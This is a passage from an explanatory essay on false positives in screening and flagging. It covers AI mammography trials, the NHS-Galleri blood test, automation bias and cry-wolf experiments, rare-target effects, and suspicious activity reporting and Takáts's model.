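| Older software, United States | 4.15 and 4.20 | 98 and 128 | About 600 |
| MASAI, Sweden | 5.0 and 6.4 | 15 and 15 | About 0 |
| PRAIM, Germany | 5.7 and 6.7 | 33 and 31 | Fewer in total |
| National programme, Denmark | 7.0 and 8.2 | 24 and 16 | Fewer in total |
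| Google's software, England | 7.5 and 9.3 | 47 and 56 | 5 |

The figure of 600 should not be taken literally, because the older software may have found no extra cancers. The MASAI figure could be as high as about 0.7 because of rounding.

Better AI is not the only possible explanation for the contrast. The newer programs are better at reading images, but clinics also used them differently. The score in MASAI could reduce the attention a mammogram received as well as increase it, while the older marks could only increase it. The trial changed the software and the procedure at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The clinics also started with different false-alarm rates, one healthy woman in ten for the American radiologists and one in 65 for the Swedish ones. How readily radiologists defer to a mark matters as well.

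ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used an OR rule followed by a check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software read mammograms alongside two radiologists. If it gave a mammogram a high enough score, the case went to a conference of radiologists, even if both readers had cleared it. The conference could still reject the case before anyone contacted the woman. This arrangement outperformed ordinary double reading.

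Threshold drift also affected Google's software. The researchers tested it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to reset the threshold because the new cases differed from the old ones.

### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers grow so slowly that the person dies of something else before the cancer causes symptoms. Finding such a cancer is called *overdiagnosis*. The patient may then have surgery, radiation or years of anxiety with no possible benefit.

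Precision doesn't show how many of the cancers a test finds are harmless. A pathologist who examines a biopsy can see that the cells are cancerous, but usually can't tell what they would have done if left alone. An overdiagnosed cancer therefore counts as a true positive and raises the test's precision, so a test that is especially good at finding harmless cancers could have excellent precision. If 50 of a test's 100 positive results are cancers, its precision is 50%, whether all 50 would have been fatal or 20 of them were harmless.

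A randomised trial with long follow-up can estimate the amount of overdiagnosis. At first the screened group has more diagnoses because screening finds cancers earlier. If all of those cancers would eventually have caused symptoms, the unscreened group catches up after screening stops. Any excess that remains after many years is overdiagnosis.

*Screening for Prostate Cancer* reports on the prostate part of the PLCO trial, in which researchers offered annual blood tests for six years to half of 76,693 men. After up to 13 years, the screened group had 4,250 diagnoses, 435 more than the other group's 3,815. Prostate cancer killed 3.7 per 10,000 men a year in the screened group and 3.4 in the other, a difference that chance could explain. If all 435 extra diagnoses were overdiagnoses, they made up about a tenth of the screened group's total.

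The true share could be larger, because many men in the comparison group had the same blood test on their own. Those tests shrink the difference between the groups and make any lives saved harder to detect. The true share could also be smaller, because the researchers had followed only 57% of the men for the full 13 years and the comparison group may still have been catching up.

MASAI is too recent for this kind of estimate. The software found about 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. So roughly one in seven of the extra cancers would have been diagnosed between screenings. The next round of screening would have found some of the others, and some might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and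 had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive tumours are less likely to be harmless than those confined to the milk ducts, but small tumours that have not spread are expected from both early detection and overdiagnosis. If the software mainly found cancers earlier, fewer should be found in the same women at their next screening.

### One blood test for many cancers

Under the OR rule, a dozen independent tests for different cancers, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, would wrongly flag about 11% of healthy people. Multi-cancer blood tests avoid this by looking for a signal that many cancers share and setting one threshold for all of them. The best known, GRAIL's Galleri, checks DNA fragments in the blood for chemical tags typical of tumours. If it finds a signal, it predicts where the cancer is.

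The NHS-Galleri trial randomised 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England. Nurses took blood from all of them once a year for three years, but the laboratory tested only half the samples and stored the rest. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the group whose blood was tested. Sensitivity here means the share of all cancers diagnosed within 12 months that the test had flagged.

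| Round | Positive results | Cancers | False positives | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 722 | 419 | 303 | 58.0% | 37.2% |
| Second | 518 | 261 | 257 | 50.4% | 27.1% |
| Third | 561 | 257 | 304 | 45.8% | 26.7% |

The design kept false positives rare, as intended. The false-positive rate over all rounds was 0.45%, compared with between 0.98% and 19.9% for screening tests that look for a single cancer. Someone who took the test every year for 25 years would have about an 11% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the errors were independent. But because the threshold was so strict, the test missed more than two-thirds of cancers. It caught 89% of liver and bile duct cancers but only 2.5% of melanomas.

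Neal and colleagues expected precision to fall after the first round, which finds a backlog of cancers built up over years. The base rate hardly dropped, though, with about 1.6% of participants diagnosed with cancer within a year of the first test and about 1.5% within a year of each later test. Precision fell in the second round because sensitivity dropped. If the second round had been as sensitive as the first, its precision would have stayed at about 58%. The first round seems to have removed the cancers that the test detects most easily. Precision fell again in the third round, mostly because the false-positive rate rose from 0.40% to 0.50%.

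The test's false-positive rate also rises with age, from 0.18% for people in their fifties to 0.76% for those in their seventies. But it finds correspondingly more cancers in older people, so about half of its positive results are correct at any age. Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, was less precise for older patients.

Some of the false positives may have been early detections. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer within the next two rounds, and in 44 of them the cancer was where the test had predicted. At the trial's average cancer rate, only about nine of 303 people would be diagnosed in two years. Counting all 54 as true positives would raise the first round's precision to 66%. A screening test's measured precision therefore depends on how long researchers wait before they call a result false.

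A second test can rule out some false positives. *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence* describes a study of 10,006 women who took a different blood test, CancerSEEK. The test's precision was 19.4% alone and 40.6% when a positive result also had to be confirmed by a whole-body scan. The scan therefore reduced false positives from about four to about one and a half for each cancer detected.

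### What the blood test changed

Doctors grade the spread of a cancer from stage I, small and local, to stage IV, spread to distant organs. The trial's main aim was to reduce stage III and IV diagnoses for 12 kinds of cancer, and Levin-Scherz (2026) says in *Grail multicancer early detection test* that the researchers hoped for a 20% reduction. Instead, Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Effect of Screening with Multicancer Early-Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* that the rate was 3% higher in the tested group, with a margin of error from 8% lower to 14% higher. Stage IV diagnoses alone were 14% lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Fewer than 1% of participants had an adverse event related to the trial, and none of these events was serious.

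The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026) reports 3,637 cancers in the group given the test and 3,400 in the group without it, counting cancers found by any means. The test flagged 937 cancers, but the tested group had only 237 more than the other group, so most of the flagged cancers would evidently have been found during the trial anyway. The 864 false positives amount to 0.9 for each cancer the test flagged but about 3.6 for each additional diagnosis. Given the role of chance, the second ratio could be anywhere between about 2 and 12. Some of the 237 may also be overdiagnosed, which the researchers have yet to report on.

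The American lung scans were shown to save lives even though only about 4% of their positive results were correct, while Galleri, with about half correct, has not yet been shown to do so. The lung trial had years longer to count deaths, so the comparison slightly favors the scans. The group tested with Galleri also had 20% fewer cancers diagnosed in an emergency, which may matter. But earlier diagnosis helps only if treatment works better when it starts earlier, and precision does not measure that.

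The evidence has divided experts. Levin-Scherz quotes an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that answered the question of whether the test is ready for population-wide screening with "an unambiguous 'no.'" Anthony Letai, director of the US National Cancer Institute, also thinks that the data do not support widespread use, as The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026) reports. A committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration was split, and one member changed his vote twice, according to McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*

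People outside the trial may have waited longer to learn whether they had cancer, because the trial referred people with positive results to the same clinics that see patients with symptoms. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (2026) compared the eight English regions that took part with the 13 that did not, using almost 1.9 million referrals for suspected lung, upper digestive, or head and neck cancer. In the trial's first six months, the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for an answer rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the participating regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% elsewhere. After adjustment, the difference between these changes was 3.4 percentage points. It was 4.8 points in the next six months and was no longer statistically significant after that.

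The test's positive results are unlikely to explain all of this increase. Referrals for these cancers rose by about 24 per 100,000 people more in the participating regions than elsewhere. If those regions hold a proportionate share of England's population, around 20 million people, that is nearly 5,000 extra referrals. The whole first round of testing produced only 722 positive results. Publicity for the trial may have prompted more people to see a doctor, or the regions may have differed in some other way.

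## Experiments on the people who review flagged cases

Many organisations rely on human reviewers to clear false flags before anyone acts on them. Suppose the bank employs a reviewer who confirms 90% of the frauds she sees and wrongly confirms 5% of the honest payments. From the list produced by one weak source, she confirms 45 frauds and 500 honest payments, so her precision is about 8%. From the list produced by ten such sources under the OR rule, she confirms 90 frauds and about 4,780 honest payments, and her precision falls below 2%. She clears 95% of the false flags both times, but almost ten times as many get past her with the second list. To keep that number at 500, she would have to wrongly confirm only one honest payment in 190 instead of one in 20, while reviewing a list almost ten times as long.

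Review therefore removes the extra false positives only if reviewers get better at clearing cases as more are flagged. They may have more data and more advice from machines, and psychologists have tested how both affect people's judgement.

### Information and confidence

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave a man's case file, in four parts, to 32 people with varying amounts of training in psychology. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about the man and said how sure they were. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would have scored 20%.

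Paul Slovic ran a similar experiment with eight expert horse-race handicappers. From a list of 88 facts about a horse, each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. According to the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), Slovic then gave them those facts for 40 past races, with the horses' names removed, and they predicted each race once with each set of facts. Each race had ten horses, according to Collins's *Additional information*, so guessing would have picked the winner 10% of the time.

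*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies with the same general result. In one, college football experts predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams, starting with six statistics on each team and receiving six more at a time (described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011).

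| Experiment | Information | Accuracy, first and last | Confidence, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp | 1 to 4 parts of a case file | 26% and 28% | 33% and 53% |
| Slovic | 5 to 40 facts per horse | 17% and 17% | 19% and over 30% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 6 to 30 statistics per team | 63% and 67% | 68% and 79% |

The extra information in these experiments may still have had some value. The football experts improved by four percentage points. Slovic's handicappers made only 320 predictions at each level of information, so a real change of a few points could have gone unnoticed. They had also picked their most useful facts first. With more information, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. But all eight became more confident, which their average accuracy did not justify.

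Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not allow for how badly they use additional information. Slovic found direct evidence of this when he had the handicappers judge some races twice. Their two rankings of the same race differed more when they had more information, according to a passage from his 1973 talk reproduced in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020). The Center for the Study of Intelligence notes that much of what an analyst receives is further detail on things she has already taken into account. This detail makes her conclusion look better supported without testing it, much as copies of one tip mislead a system that counts each copy as new evidence.

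Information that seems relevant can also make judgements worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports that basketball fans who bet real money earned less when they knew the teams' names, but still believed the names helped them. But contradictory evidence can lower people's confidence. In an experiment from the 1980s, people who had to give a range for an unknown quantity became less overconfident with more information, because their estimates improved and they widened their ranges.

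Higher confidence doesn't always lead to more flagged cases, because reviewers can also become more confident that a case is innocent. But suppose an organisation acts on every case that its reviewers are at least 75% sure is guilty. If adding data to the files raises the reviewers' confidence by ten points and their accuracy by only two, the organisation will act on more cases and be wrong about more of them. Threshold drift can therefore happen in the reviewers as well as in the software.

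### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a flag, without enough independent checking. A reviewer makes an error of *commission* when she follows wrong advice, for instance by confirming a false flag, which leaves a false positive on the list of flagged cases. She makes an error of *omission* when she overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. Errors of omission are harder to notice because those cases were never on the list.

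In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

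*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this and later research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. A related problem is complacency, or checking an automated system too little. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, and practice alone does not cure it. Letting people experience the machine's failures during training has reduced complacency in some experiments, but people who check more can still follow wrong advice.

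In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists were shown a suggested rating for each mammogram and told that it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

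| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was, the error that lets false positives through. The study's measure of this bias was 4.0 in the inexperienced group, 2.4 in the middle group and 1.2 in the most experienced group.

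The effect is probably smaller in a clinic. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not advice with no advice, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. The AI was also simulated, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product they use.

### Newer experiments with real software

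*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a commercial program for detecting aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with the program and without it, at least four weeks apart. The program had wrongly marked a normal artery on ten of the scans. The table compares the two sets of readings.

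| Readers, three per group | False marks rated "certainly not present" (of 30) | Follow-up MRI scans advised for false marks | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 and 7 | 9 and 21 | 69% and 100% | 19% and 34% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 and 14 | 7 and 9 | 97% and 97% | 30% and 21% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 and 19 | 8 and 6 | 97% and 94% | 12% and 6% |

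The residents, who had less than a year's practice in reading brain scans, deferred to the program's false marks, but they also found every aneurysm. If they had instead added flags at random until they reached the same false-positive rate, their sensitivity would have risen only to about 75%, so the program did help them. The neuroradiologists showed no sign of deferring. With three readers in each group and 20 scans, only the largest of these changes can be distinguished from chance, and the rise in the residents' false-positive rate is too small. The researchers picked ten of the scans because the program had correctly marked an aneurysm in them, so the experiment was a poor test of whether readers miss aneurysms that the program fails to mark.

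Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark from the AI even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk of ignoring one that turned out to be right. This pressure to defer does not come from misplaced trust, and more experience would not necessarily remove it.

A British experiment published in July 2026 did test errors of omission. As AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports, ten readers examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

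The result was the opposite for false marks. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. One possible reason is that low scores reassured readers about areas they would otherwise have found suspicious. The tool marked anything that scored 10 or more on a scale of 0 to 100, and it showed the score beside each mark. One healthy woman's mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read the images without the tool, but only two did with it.

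But all the readers worked alone first and with the tool second. If they had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is what happened in these two groups of cases. The eye-tracking data only weakly support the idea that they stopped looking. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on a spot 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47. That drop is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so readers probably looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them.

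Results from other recent experiments fall between these extremes. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study in Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice about a third of the time. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, wrong advice reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The AI's overall effect was still positive in both groups, even though the AI itself performed poorly. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* also found better overall accuracy with AI, using 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer.

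Readers can show automation bias and still be more accurate overall with a tool, because most of its advice is right. In the British test, the tool missed 35% of the 40 cancers. If a tool missed only 10%, and readers' sensitivity to those cancers fell by the same 32 points, their overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points. They would make up that loss if the tool raised their sensitivity to the cancers it marks by 3.6 points. Experiments that use many wrong suggestions are therefore a poor guide to whether a clinic should use the software, although they detect automation bias well.

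AI advice can also raise confidence by itself, as extra information did for Slovic's handicappers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their answers. When they changed a rating, it was often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. An organisation that treats the reviewer's confidence as a second opinion would then count the AI's output twice.

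### The cry-wolf effect

People who get many false alarms may instead begin to ignore alarms or respond to them late. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Axelsson expected security officers to react this way.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task on a screen while watching for system failures with the help of an automatic alarm. The alarm tended to miss failures for some students and to raise false alarms for others. In the title, compliance means responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't.

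False alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to affect only reliance. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did. Students who had seen the alarm go off for no reason apparently concluded that it was unreliable in general, so they also stopped trusting it when it was silent. This hurt their performance because they then had to watch the system themselves while doing the tracking task.

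People also respond less often when fewer alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms that were true. This was a poor strategy if the students could not tell true alarms from false ones. When a quarter of alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them catches only a quarter of the real emergencies, and three-quarters of her responses are still wasted. If a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted response, she should answer every alarm.

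The effect does not always appear outside the laboratory. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at American control centres, about 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. They had often redirected the aircraft before the warning came. This was an analysis of records, not an experiment, but it suggests that people can cope with many false alarms if they have a good way to judge each one themselves.

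The number of frauds a bank's reviewers see depends largely on which flagged payments they skip. Suppose they have time to examine 10,000 payments properly, which is their *review budget*. With one weak source, they can open almost the whole list of 10,049 payments and will see about 50 frauds. With ten sources under the OR rule, the list grows to about 95,700 payments. If they open 10,000 at random, they will see only about ten frauds, so the extra data have made them worse off. If they start with the payments that set off the most alarms, they will see about 99.

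### When reviewers defer and when they ignore alarms

Past accuracy is probably the most important condition. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim, Schramm and colleagues showed their readers five correct marks before the test. In the cry-wolf experiments, the alarms were wrong often enough for people to notice. If a system becomes less precise after its operator adds data, reviewers could therefore start to treat it differently, but perhaps only after a period of trusting it as much as before.

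How hard it is to check the machine's advice also matters. A reviewer who can't easily form her own view, because she is inexperienced or the case is hard, has little to weigh against that advice. The controllers, by contrast, could follow the aircraft themselves. Time pressure can lead people to agree with the machine when they have to give a verdict on every case in a few seconds, as press reports describe in some military targeting, because agreeing is the easiest way to do so. It can also lead them to ignore alarms, if they can leave them unanswered while they do other work.

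Incentives also differ between jobs. The radiologists who feared legal trouble had a reason to act on every mark, because a patient or a court might later ask why they had not. A reviewer whose manager counts how many cases she closes has a reason to dismiss them if that takes less work than confirming them. None of these experiments varied such incentives, so it is unclear how much they affect reviewers' decisions compared with experience or the machine's track record.

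Reviewers can ignore many of a tool's marks and still trust it when it marks nothing. The British mammography readers dismissed more of the tool's false marks than of their own suspicions, yet they missed more of the cancers that it left unmarked. This can be a sensible way to treat a system with a low threshold. If a tool marks 95% of cancers and 40% of healthy women, a mark multiplies the odds of cancer by only about 2.4, while the lack of one divides them by 12. But this tool missed a third of the cancers, so the readers' mistake, if they made one, was to rely that heavily on the lack of a mark.

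Taib and colleagues suggested that makers of such tools should concentrate on reducing misses without increasing the number of marks, since readers may dismiss false marks by themselves. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Kim, Schramm and colleagues found that AI cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, but their readers used the marks as a starting point and many trusted the program not to miss anything.

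### When true cases become rare

More data can also change how often reviewers see a true case. Two well-known lines of research seem to conflict on what happens when reviewers rarely see one.

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. About half of the dots were blue throughout for one group, while the share gradually fell to 6% for another. By the end, people in the second group were calling dots blue that they had called purple at the start. This happened even when the researchers warned people about it or offered them money for staying consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer shades blue.

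The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject proposals they would have accepted earlier. The proposal experiment is closest to the work of a content moderator or compliance officer, who has to apply a written standard to unclear cases.

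The effect lowers precision more than a fall in the base rate alone would. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of true cases and 10% of innocent ones. If half of the cases she sees are true, her precision is 90%. If only 6% are true, her precision falls to 36%, even if her standards stay the same. If she also widens her idea of a violation, so that she confirms 20% of innocent cases, her precision falls to 22%.

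*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the opposite error. People searched cluttered images for a tool, in a task meant to resemble checking luggage by X-ray. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People gave up sooner when tools were rare, often before they had searched long enough to find one.

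Other researchers questioned whether people had really failed to see the targets they missed. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Many people had evidently pressed the "no" key out of habit and noticed their mistake at once. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, used images more like real luggage scans, and the extra misses persisted even when people could correct themselves.

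Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the six knew they were in a study and may have been more attentive.

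One difference between the tasks is that Levari and colleagues' participants could see each dot clearly and had to decide whether it was blue, while Wolfe and colleagues' participants knew what a tool looks like but had to find one. Someone can widen a category and still miss its members if she stops searching before she sees them. For example, a content moderator could become stricter about the words she reads and still overlook a banned symbol in the corner of a picture.

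Rarity can also change how people judge things they have seen. Wolfe and colleagues later found that when targets were rare, people reported fewer false targets as well as fewer true ones, so they had become more reluctant to say yes. In Levari and colleagues' experiments, participants instead became more willing to say yes when targets were rare.

The two groups of researchers found a likely reason when they worked together. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and two colleagues varied whether people were told after each answer if it was right. As targets became rare, people who got this feedback called fewer unclear items targets, while people who didn't called more. People who keep hearing that their positive answers are wrong learn that targets are rare and demand more evidence. Without feedback, they may keep expecting about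 as many targets as before and accept weaker examples to reach that number.

The results therefore don't conflict, but they predict different errors for different reviewers. A fraud investigator who soon hears from the customer whether a payment was genuine is more likely to become too reluctant to confirm fraud. A moderator who seldom learns whether her decisions were right is more likely to start applying the rule too broadly. Both predictions extrapolate from short laboratory tasks with simple images, and none of these experiments followed people reviewing payments or posts for months.

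Adding data can raise or lower the share of true cases in a reviewer's queue. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe on software that clears the least suspicious mammograms before a radiologist sees them. If 0.4% of women screened have cancer and the software safely removes half of the images, the share among the rest rises only to 0.8%. Wolfe wondered whether radiologists would behave as if it had risen much more. The bank's OR rule lowers the share. About one flagged payment in 200 is a fraud with one source, and about one in 960 with ten sources. A reviewer who opens 100 payments a day would go from seeing a fraud every two days to seeing one every two weeks.

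## Operating records from fraud detection and content moderation

Banks and online platforms check far more cases than any laboratory study does, and their records show how many cases a system flagged, how many of those an investigator confirmed and how many are still pending. The records seldom show how many true cases the system missed, because hardly anyone examines the cases it didn't flag. They also don't show whether flags increased because there was more crime, because the system had more data, or because the people who run it had stronger incentives to report doubtful cases.

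More crime by itself makes the list of flagged cases much longer only if a large share of the flags are correct. The bank in the opening example flags 90 frauds and 9,999 honest payments out of 1,000,000. If the number of frauds doubled to 200 and nothing else changed, it would flag 180 frauds and 9,998 honest payments, so its list would grow by less than 1%. If a system with such low precision suddenly flags 50% more cases, the likely cause is a change in its data, its threshold or the behaviour of honest customers.

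### From an alert to an investigation

American banks monitor payments with software that raises alerts. An employee reviews each alert, sometimes asks the customer about it, and either dismisses it or files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau that keeps the reports in a database investigators can search. *Project Hertha*, a report from the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, cites research suggesting that up to 95% of the alerts in many banks' systems may be false. SARs should be more precise than alerts because bank staff have already dismissed many false alerts.

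Banks must also file a currency transaction report for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it is suspicious. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest filing volumes.

| Fiscal year | SARs | Currency transaction reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

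Suspicious activity reports (SARs) rose by about 12% in three years. Some draw on more data than before, because American law lets financial institutions share information with one another about suspected money laundering. In 2025, institutions mentioned such sharing in 65,480 SARs, up from the 48,223 reported in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. But those were only 1.4% of all SARs, so sharing can explain little of the total.

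Reporting rules also lead banks to file SARs when they suspect nothing. Many American states allow the sale of cannabis, but federal law still restricts it, so banks routinely file SARs on cannabis businesses. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) reports that in about 80% of these filings, the bank only records that it has a cannabis business as a customer. These filings are accurate and follow the rules, but an investigator looking for money launderers learns little from them.

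Sometimes the cause of a sharp change in a count can't be determined from the count alone. Reports that mentioned suspected human smuggling fell by 62%, from 29,266 in 2024 to 11,018 in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN* (2026). Smuggling may have declined, but money transfer companies and similar businesses filed about 97% of these reports, so a change in how a few of them filed could have had the same effect.

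Results can also improve without more reports. According to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), Britain received 866,616 SARs in the year to March 2025, 0.6% fewer than the year before, while the authorities denied suspects a record £382.6 million. A few large cases can produce a record total, so one such year is weak evidence that the reports got better.

### How many reports prove useful

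FinCEN publishes several measures of how investigators use its data, but none of them is a precision rate. Some of the best figures come from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one report to FinCEN. Those reports include currency transaction reports, which banks file on any shop that deposits a lot of cash. Only 11.7% of the IRS investigations began with a report to FinCEN, and about nine in ten of those reports were SARs, so roughly one investigation in ten started from a SAR.

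That is a share of investigations, not of reports. To estimate the share of reports, one can add up FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes, which cover financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and organised crime. People under investigation in these programmes appeared in about 20,000 of the SARs filed in 2025, or 0.4%. The true share of useful reports could be higher, because 464 agencies can search the database and a report may become useful years later. It could also be lower, because a report can name a suspect without helping the investigation.

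FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of the database, and 90% said it helped them find new leads. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low. The question was also about the database as a whole, so every user could find it useful even if most of the 4.8 million new SARs each year never helped anyone.

Agencies search the database far more than they read it from start to finish. They ran 63.9 million searches in 2025, most of them through their own connected systems. An unnecessary report in a searchable database creates some work for the bank and reduces the customer's privacy somewhat, but it takes up an investigator's time only if a search returns it. In a queue that reviewers have to clear, every unnecessary report takes up some of their limited time.

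### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed mathematically how fines can make banks file so many reports that the reports lose their value. The investigators in his model respond sensibly to every report, but they learn less from each one when banks report almost everything. Unlike people in the psychological cry-wolf effect, they never get tired or lose trust.

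In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which produces either a warning or no warning, and then it decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not how suspicious the bank found the transfer, and then chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting a legitimate transfer.

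Let *p* be the probability that a transfer without a warning is laundering, *I* the chance that investigators uncover the truth about an unreported transfer, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. The bank saves money by reporting even transfers that seem innocent once

*p* × *I* × *F* > *c*

Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering, and that monitoring gives a warning for 90% of those and 10% of honest ones. A transfer without a warning then has a 0.11% chance of being laundering. Suppose also that investigators uncover the truth about 5% of unreported transfers, that monitoring a transfer costs $1 and that filing a report costs $50. The bank's cheapest policy depends on the fine:

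| Fine | Cheapest policy | Reports per million transfers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $14,200 | Skip monitoring and risk the fine | 0 | None |
| $14,200 to $892,000 | Report transfers with a warning | 108,000 | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Report every transfer | 1,000,000 | 1% |

With the highest fines, the bank has the same information as before, but it flags every transfer, which puts it at the top right corner of its ROC curve. Precision then equals the base rate, so investigators do no better than if they picked transfers at random. As fines increase, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to where they would be if banks filed nothing. Takáts calls this an information Laffer curve, after the idea that tax revenue rises and then falls as tax rates go up.

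In the model, better data also make over-reporting less likely. If monitoring gave a warning for 99% of laundering and only 1% of honest transfers, the bank could be much surer that a transfer without a warning was honest, so it would report everything only if the fine exceeded about $9.8 million, instead of $892,000.

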